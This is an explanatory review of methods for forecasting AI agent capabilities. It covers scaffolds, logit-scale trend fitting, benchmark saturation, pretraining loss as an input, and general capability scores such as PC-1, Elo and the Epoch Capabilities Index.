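# Methods for Forecasting the Capabilities of AI Agents

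## What a forecast of agent capability consists of

Forecasting the capabilities of AI agents means estimating which tasks AI systems will be able to carry out on their own, and when. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from safety policy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to what their models can do. To have protections ready in time, a company needs to know roughly when a capability will arrive. Governments also need forecasts, because laws and budgets change more slowly than models do.

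### The agent and its scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is the software that gives it tools, prompts and memory so that it can act as an agent. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes the agent's cycle in three steps. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains an action, such as a command to print a file. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine and collects the output. It then adds the output to the memory, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. In the *Cybench* agent, the memory held only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, so the model lost earlier details unless it had repeated them.

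Some scaffolds add much more to a model than others. In their comparison of methods for forecasting agents, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave models two command shells and a file editor, stopped every run after 50 messages, and added nothing else. Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation METR, used a more elaborate scaffold for OpenAI's o1. Before each step, the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed it and three that ignored it, and rated all six twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating.

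Elicitation is the use of scaffolds, prompts and computation to get the best performance out of a model. It can matter as much as the choice of model. Pimpale and colleagues used their own plain scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and solved about 33% of the problems in a software repair benchmark. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Top scaffolds typically use more computation on each problem and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing a test.

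This gap did not close as models improved in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Starace had registered the opposite prediction in advance, on the reasoning that a strong model needs less help. Changing the scaffold moved accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, and the largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, on the harder of the two levels. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault (counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points) and because the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two.

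The fit between model and scaffold matters as well. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing the results of published papers from their code. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, but 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent.

Other comparisons have found much smaller differences between scaffolds. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither commercial scaffold did better than METR's default ones with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that each model's pass rates varied by no more than 8 points across scaffolds, although the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well from one scaffold to another,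 and credits the variety of its training data. The effect of the scaffold also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the agreement between scaffolds on how models rank at 0.15 for a set of web tasks and 0.85 for an earlier version of the paper-reproduction benchmark, where 1 would be full agreement. Taken together, these comparisons most likely mean that two carefully built scaffolds often give similar results, while a neglected or ill-fitting one can hide much of what a model can do.

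A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. A trend line through scores from different scaffolds mixes progress in models with progress in elicitation, and the second can easily outweigh the first. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for the same Claude model under two scaffolds. Papers in the field present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, one from their own uniform scaffold and one that added the best public results. Their forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87% on the same benchmark. Kwa and colleagues treat their measurements as a lower bound, because they spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models and very little on the rest.

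### Input, proxy and target

Any forecast of agent capability has three parts, though forecasters do not always name them. The input is a quantity that forecasters can project with some confidence, such as the date or the amount of training compute. The proxy is a measure that stands in for ability. The target is what the forecast predicts, which may be a benchmark score, a task length, or a milestone such as the automation of some kind of work.

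The January 2026 forecast is a simple example. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates, which need no forecasting, as the input. From these they projected a proxy, the Elo rating of the best models, which is based on people's choices between pairs of model answers. They then converted the projected rating into the target, the share of software problems solved. Either step can fail separately. Ratings might stop rising at the old pace, or a model whose answers people prefer might be mediocre at repairing software.

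Forecasts can use computation or dates as inputs. Computation plausibly causes ability, but companies no longer publish the figures for most leading models. Dates are available, and although they don't cause ability, Pimpale and colleagues suggest that they work because they sum up two things that have grown together, training compute and better algorithms. A trend based on dates therefore won't reflect a change in either one.

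The forecaster must also decide which models to include in the fit. Most work on agents concerns the frontier, the best performance of any known model at a given date or level of compute. In practice, a model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. The frontier is the natural thing to forecast because it determines which tasks AI can take over at a given time, but fitting only frontier models leaves few data points. A year with thirty new models may add only four or five.

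Vagueness about the target can seriously weaken a forecast, because targets that sound nearly alike can have very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. The review also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

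Three benchmarks serve as targets again and again:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the issue trackers of open-source Python projects. The agent gets the description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood at the time, and it passes if its change satisfies a set of tests that it cannot see.
- Cybench consists of 40 security exercises from professional-level competitions, in which the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest exercise and almost 25 hours for the hardest.
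- RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning, each with a time rating of eight hours. A score of 1 matches the human expert baseline, and higher scores are possible.

A benchmark score is itself a proxy measure for most readers, who care about software work or cyberattacks and not about 500 particular problems.

### Why forecasters fit an S-shaped curve

A success rate must lie between 0% and 100%, but a straight-line forecast can go outside that range. Suppose the best agent solves 50% of a benchmark in one year and 73% in the next. A straight line through those points gives 96% for the third year and 119% for the fourth.

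The usual remedy is to draw the line on a different scale. The logit of a success rate p is the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 50% the odds are even and the logit is 0. At 73% the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logit is about 1. The line therefore climbs one unit a year and reaches 2 and then 3. To turn logits back into success rates one uses the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that undoes the logit:

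σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This gives 88% for the third year and 95% for the fourth. Steady progress in logits therefore looks slow at first in percentage terms, then fast, then slow again near the top. This pattern is a reasonable assumption for a benchmark with a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, but early scores fit many different curves about equally well.

The curve also needs a ceiling, which can be above or below 1. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues set it at 1.67, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's makers thought achievable. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, it can be below 1 if some tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject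 correct solutions. An able and honest agent might therefore never pass about 82 problems, a sixth of the benchmark.

### Saturation, backtests and error

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions. The differences among the top models must lie within statistical noise, and their scores must be close to the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated. On the 39-task paper-reproduction test from Nadgir and colleagues, for example, the best agent scored 100% and the next best agents scored 97.4%, a difference of one task.

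Saturation limits how far ahead a benchmark can be used to forecast, because scores near the ceiling barely change even as agents improve. Flaws in the benchmark make those scores even harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, a sign that the benchmark had leaked into their training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

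A forecast for 2030 cannot be checked until 2030, so researchers use backtests, in which they fit a method to older data and score its predictions of newer data. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some of these backtests spanned as little as two months, and success over so short a period is weak evidence that a method can forecast three years ahead.

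Forecasters commonly score a backtest by its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 2, 2 and 10 percentage points have squares of 4, 4 and 100, which average 36, so the RMSE is 6 points. The plain average of the errors is about 4.7 points. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, which suits this field because large errors are the ones that catch people unprepared.

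### Four questions and five approaches

Four questions help in comparing methods that otherwise have little in common:

1. What data does the method need, and can an outsider get them?
2. Does the output mean something to a reader? An Elo rating is meaningless without the ratings of other models, whereas "half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours" needs little explanation.
3. How badly does a wrong proxy hurt? Some errors shift a predicted date by months and others by decades.
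4. How has the method scored, both in backtests and against results that came in after its forecasts?

The methods fall into five groups. Direct prediction fits a curve that relates date, compute or a model's training error to a benchmark score. A second approach predicts a general capability score, a single number for overall ability, and converts it into a benchmark score. Time-horizon extrapolation measures the length of task, in human working time, that agents complete with a given probability, and extends the trend. Models of AI development simulate the process that produces progress, including the research that AI systems may come to do themselves. The last approach uses the judgement of AI researchers in surveys, practised forecasters or traders on prediction markets.

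## Predicting benchmark scores directly from compute, loss or release date

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to plot past scores against a single input and extend the curve. The main advantage of this method is that it assumes little. A forecaster needs no theory of general ability, only a list of models with their scores and either their release dates or their training compute. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so the forecaster has little freedom to fit it to an expected answer. The inputs also change smoothly. Calendar time does so by definition, and Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the compute used in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection.) Forecasting the score directly from the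 input also introduces fewer sources of error than going through an intermediate measure.

### Fitting the curve

The forecaster first picks out the frontier models. When the input is release date, these are the models that no earlier model outscored. Pimpale and colleagues apply the same rule to compute, counting a model if no model that used less compute outscored it. The choice of input can therefore change which models count. For example, if a model released in January scores 20% and one released in April scores 15% with a tenth of the compute, the April model is on the frontier by compute but not by date.

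The next step is to fit the S-shaped curve to the frontier points:

y = σ(ax + b)

Here y is the benchmark score and x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The slope a sets how fast the logit rises with x, and b shifts the curve left or right.

If the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year, its logit rises from −1.39 to 0, so the line climbs 1.39 a year. Extended another year, the line reaches +1.39, which the sigmoid converts to 80%, and after a third year it reaches 2.77, or 94%. With more than two frontier points, the line will not pass through all of them, so the forecaster picks the a and b that leave the smallest errors.

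In the same example, if compute doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. The logit then rises by about 3.5 for every tenfold increase in compute. As long as compute keeps growing at that pace, forecasts from compute and from release date both give 80% for the following year. If the doubling time stretches to eighteen months, the forecast from compute drops to 67%, while the forecast from release date stays at 80%. Compute is therefore the better input for forecasting the effect of a slowdown in spending.

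Frontier selection also tends to make the fitted points a little too high, and more so on small benchmarks. A model that got a lucky score stays on the frontier and keeps later, slightly weaker models off it until another model beats that score.

### Scores near zero and near the ceiling

The fit depends heavily on where the scores lie. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, such as Cybench, going from one solved task to two raises the score from 2.5% to 5% and the logit by 0.72, which is about half a year of progress at the pace of the example above. Going from 20 solved tasks to 21 raises the logit by only 0.1, less than a month of progress. An agent that solves no tasks has no finite logit, because its odds are zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

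Small chance differences in low scores can therefore move a forecast by years. If the best agent solves one of the 40 tasks in the first year and two in the second, the line reaches 50% about five years after the first measurement. If it solves three in the second year, the line reaches 50% in a little over three years.

When scores approach a benchmark's ceiling, the forecast depends on where the forecaster thinks that ceiling is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 is 0.37 logits on a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, but 0.92 logits, two and a half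 times as much, on one that runs from the guessing floor of 25% to a ceiling of 93%. It is hard to choose between the two curves from the scores alone.

One-step forecasts are therefore most useful when a benchmark is partly solved, with several frontier scores between roughly 20% and 80%. This makes them less useful for safety planners, who most want a warning while agents still fail at nearly every task.

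### Scaled compute, and why dates replaced it

Training compute predicts ability poorly when developers train their models in different ways. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often build one that is smaller than ideal for their training budget and train it on far more text. This "overtraining" produces less ability per unit of training compute.

Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by using scaled compute, the least compute that would reach the same predicted loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The prediction comes from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which relates loss L to the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens D (words or pieces of words):

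L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from experiments. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the published constants, a model with about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about half the compute. The 8-billion-parameter model's scaled compute is therefore about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is its position on the horizontal axis.

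The correction requires both N and D, which companies stopped publishing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Such secrecy is now common, so Pimpale and colleagues had only release dates to forecast agents from. They lost little accuracy, since one-step forecasts from dates and from compute had similar errors in their backtests.

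### What the inputs leave out

Training compute does not measure improvements in algorithms. Two models trained with the same compute three years apart can differ greatly in ability, so a curve fitted to one family of models will underestimate later families. Release date reflects these improvements, but a forecast based on it assumes they will continue at their average pace over the fitted period.

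The more serious omission is the computation used after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and is trained to produce more of whatever earned a high reward, such as code that passes its tests. Companies also let models use more computation at run time, for instance by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pimpale and colleagues count only pretraining compute, and they warn that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for run-time computation.

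This omission became important in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time when reinforcement learning, run-time computation and written reasoning all expanded. Because these changes happened within a few months, the study could not determine how much each contributed. One measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts and no external tools, and the study suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the new methods raised some scores much more than others, and a single curve relating scores to pretraining compute would have missed both the acceleration and the differences between benchmarks.

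### Averages, single tasks and "emergent" abilities

Finnveden extrapolated benchmark scores from compute in 2020, using results from the GPT-3 family of models, before language-model agents were of much use. Owen (2024) tested such extrapolations more systematically and found that average scores over many tasks were fairly predictable, while scores on single tasks were much less so. Averaging helps because tasks become solvable at different levels of compute, so many separate jumps combine into a gradual rise. This helps with forecasting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, but not with forecasting whether agents will be able to carry out one particular kind of cyberattack, which may matter more to a government.

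The jumps on single tasks led to a dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. By that definition, extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. If important abilities of agents usually arrive this way, a one-step forecast will miss them.

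Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
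|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

When an answer counts only if every token is correct, steady improvement in per-token accuracy produces scores that stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with a measure that gave partial credit, and the improvement was smooth. Using larger test sets, they also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero actually scored slightly above it.

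Their argument about the underlying progress is convincing, but it is less useful for forecasting agents than it might seem. Agent benchmarks mostly give all-or-nothing credit, and for good reason, since an agent that completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has still failed to break in. To use the smooth measure, a forecaster has to know how it converts into whole tasks solved. The conversion in the table assumes that steps are independent, which is a poor assumption for agents because they can notice a mistake and go back. It seems that sudden jumps in pass rates are often predictable in principle if the forecaster has partial-credit data and a tested conversion, rather than only a curve fitted to pass rates near zero.

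### The return of loss in 2026

Loss is a natural candidate for a smoother input. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. One takes a text that the model has not seen, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages them:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

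If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, its loss is 0.83. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Loss improves with better data and algorithms as well as with more compute, and companies can forecast it well for their own models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Outsiders could make little use of loss, because companies rarely published it and its value depends on the test text.

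In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, so the pace of AI as a whole depends mainly on how fast prediction improves. He proposed loss as a shared measure on which companies could base safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss of its models on a fixed set of its own code, kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss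 of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the old one. The steeper line is based on only a few models from a single year, and the estimated speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

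Some of the break may not be real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a worry that the figures might not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would affect comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

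Another explanation of the same data implies a different forecast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, lends this some support. As Techkoll reports, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the steep line should flatten once the backlog is gone, and extending it through 2027 would be a mistake. A few more models should show which explanation is right.

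### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data and agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The main objection is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, as summarised by Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased models' abilities but hardly changed their loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability.

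OpenAI's record supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, agents went from solving very few real software problems to solving most of SWE-bench Verified. A forecast based only on OpenAI's loss would have predicted almost no improvement in agents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a forecast from loss alone would miss. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each one and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability, from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (52%, with an interval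 from 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group. Ord had also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training, but in Ivanov's data it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. Ivanov says the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, but it is the best available estimate.

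The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss fell faster but general capability scores showed no matching break. METR researchers hypothesize, in a note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers. Improvement in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while loss was flat, and slower improvement could have kept the recent drop in loss from showing up in scores. If they are right, a forecaster would need at least loss and a measure of this skill, which nobody yet publishes.

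Some objections are to using loss as a limit on development. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also game the loss figure. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. A cap would also change the relationship between loss and ability that forecasters' curves depend on.

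Loss forecasts are also hard to interpret, and better data alone would not solve this. In response to OpenAI's chart, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI matched abilities to loss values after seeing what the models could do. An accurate forecast that loss will reach 0.70 by a certain month may therefore tell a reader very little about what agents will be able to do. Forecasting from release dates is cruder, but it at least gives a share of problems solved, and anyone with a public leaderboard can do it. A forecaster who also wants to capture the effects of reinforcement learning and run-time computation has to measure the finished models.

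## Predicting through a general capability score

Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks, and the popular benchmarks change from year to year. Two-step forecasts work around these gaps by first predicting a general capability score and then converting it into a benchmark score.

Predicting through a general capability score works only because benchmark results are correlated. A model that beats another at school mathematics will usually beat it at general knowledge and programming too. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) cites an analysis of two public leaderboards in which a single factor explained 85% of performance. If models differ mostly in general capability, a forecaster who knows a model's general level can predict a good deal about its results on tests it has not taken.

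The intermediate score also helps when data are scarce. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench results from only eight models, which is very few for estimating a trend over time, but general scores exist for far more models. A two-step forecast can estimate the trend in general scores from this larger set and use the eight results only to relate general scores to RE-Bench scores. A score that averages many tests is also more stable, because one lucky result has little effect on it.

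### PC-1

Ruan and colleagues started from a table of 77 open models' scores on eight benchmarks, including a programming test, a set of school mathematics problems and MMLU. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The researchers estimated the missing scores, which made up less than 1% of the table.

They then applied principal component analysis. With only two benchmarks, one could plot each model as a point, and because the scores rise together the points would form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component, PC-1, is a model's position along the length of that cloud. With eight benchmarks the cloud has eight dimensions, but the idea is the same. The calculation finds the weights for which the sum

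PC-1 = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₈b₈

varies most from model to model, where b₁ to b₈ are a model's benchmark results and the squares of the weights add up to 1. (Without that condition, one could increase the variation simply by making the weights larger.)

PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the table. All eight benchmarks contributed to it, so it is close to a weighted average. Two more components, one weighted towards mathematics and code and the other mostly towards programming, brought the total to about 97%.

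Within a family, PC-1 rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

PC-1 ≈ θ × log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ from family to family. A developer with better data gets more ability from the same compute, but a given level of ability relates to other benchmarks in the same way in every family. Ruan and colleagues could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to models from all the families. To make the horizontal axis easier to read, they expressed each model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it.

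Using more models helps predict the sudden jumps in performance that are hard to forecast directly. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks from the list of supposedly emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, by fitting curves to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. With dozens of models instead of five or so, the jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. The researchers could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where performance would start to rise sharply. Curves based on training compute did much worse. The researchers also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

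Their evidence on agents is more limited. They predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from ordinary benchmarks that involve no tools. The predictions for the best models were accurate, but the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits, which is plausible. Still, three correct predictions from the early days of agents aren't enough to establish whether chat-era benchmarks still predict what agents do.

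### Sloth and the problem of new families

Ruan and colleagues' equation gives each family its own slope and starting level, and estimating both takes several models of different sizes. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce this to one. They assume that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine the scores on all benchmarks. Each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

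skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

The last term lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size. The three β values are the same for every family. Only α differs, and it accounts for whatever makes a developer more or less efficient, such as data quality or post-training. If two families' small models match in size and amount of training data but differ by half a unit in reasoning, the formula predicts the same half-unit gap between their large models when those also match in size and data.

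Polo and colleagues fitted the formula to 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. The formula's errors were similar to or lower than those of a rival method that also used both model size and training tokens. A company that has trained a small model can use the formula to help judge whether a large one is worth the money.

This approach is less useful for forecasting the frontier in 2028, because most of the model families that will matter then do not exist yet. Polo and colleagues need at least one tested model to estimate α for a family. Ruan and colleagues need benchmark results to compute a model's PC-1, and results from several models to estimate how ability increases with compute in a family. Using an old family's values would miss later improvements in algorithms, as Pimpale and colleagues point out.

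Their own solution was to ignore families and fit a straight line over time to the highest PC-1 scores at each date. Like any trend based on dates, the line includes the average effect of new and better families.

### Elo ratings

PC-1 still needs a nearly complete table of benchmark results, which is hard to assemble for closed models. Pimpale and colleagues therefore based their agent forecasts on Elo ratings, which the website Chatbot Arena calculates from its visitors' votes. Nearly every publicly available frontier model has one.

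The Elo system comes from chess. It assigns ratings R so that the difference between two of them gives the chance that model A wins against model B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of its comparisons, and one that is 400 points ahead should win 91%. After each batch of votes, the website adjusts the ratings to fit the results.

An Elo rating has no maximum because a better model can always win more often, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models have mastered all of its benchmarks. This advantage may be limited in practice. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the best chess programs draw so reliably from the normal starting position that tournaments make them play from unbalanced ones. Something similar could happen in chat if all the leading models answer everyday questions well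 and people choose between them on tone or length.

Since ratings are relative, a forecast that the best model will have a rating of 1,600 means that people would prefer its answers to those of today's models by a certain margin. When such a model appears, it will be rated against different models, so its rating may differ.

For agents, the more serious weakness is that Elo is based on people comparing single answers in a conversation. These comparisons don't test whether an agent repairing software can find the right file, notice that its first attempt failed and keep going for dozens of steps. Elo is a reasonable proxy for agent skills as long as companies improve them together with chat skills. In backtests it predicted benchmark scores somewhat less well than PC-1, but its wide coverage made it the more practical choice.

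### The two equations

Pimpale and colleagues first fit a straight line from the input x, such as the release date, to the capability score z:

z = cx + d

They fit it only to frontier models, here judged by capability score. They then fit an S-shaped curve from the capability score to the benchmark score y:

y = σ(ez + f)

They use every model with a result for this curve. A weak model released last month shows what share of the benchmark a model of its general ability can solve, even though it provides no information about the frontier.

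An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how the two fit together. Suppose the best model today has an Elo rating of 1,300 and the frontier has been gaining 100 points a year. With x in years from now, the line is z = 100x + 1,300. Suppose also that the best model solves 38% of an agent benchmark and a weaker one, rated 1,200, solves 18%. Their logits are about −0.5 and −1.5, so a hundred rating points are worth one logit. That gives e = 0.01 and f = −13.5. The forecast follows:

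| Years from now | Predicted rating (z) | Logit (0.01z − 13.5) | Predicted benchmark score (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 2.5 | 92% |

Putting one equation inside the other gives

y = σ(ecx + ed + f)

This is the same kind of curve that a direct forecast uses, with ec as its slope. A two-step forecast therefore can't predict a different shape of progress, but it can place the curve better. It estimates the speed of progress from the general score and the difficulty of the benchmark from all the models tested on it. In the example, a forecaster could predict scores on a benchmark released last week, as long as a few models of different strength had been tested on it.

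Predicting through a general capability score requires the extra assumption that the relationship between general score and benchmark performance will be the same for future frontier models as for today's. Companies could break that relationship by training heavily on agent tasks, since their models would then do better on the benchmark than today's models with the same general score.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

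PC-1 needs a full table and Elo needs a crowd of voters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a score that needs neither, and the research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The formula is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

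C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

A chain of overlapping results lets the method compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0. Since σ(1) is 73%, the model's capability is 1. It scores only 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. A newer model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is 3. It scores 50% on a very hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 3. The newest model was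 tested only on the very hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 5. The method therefore places the oldest and newest models four units apart, although they have no benchmark in common.

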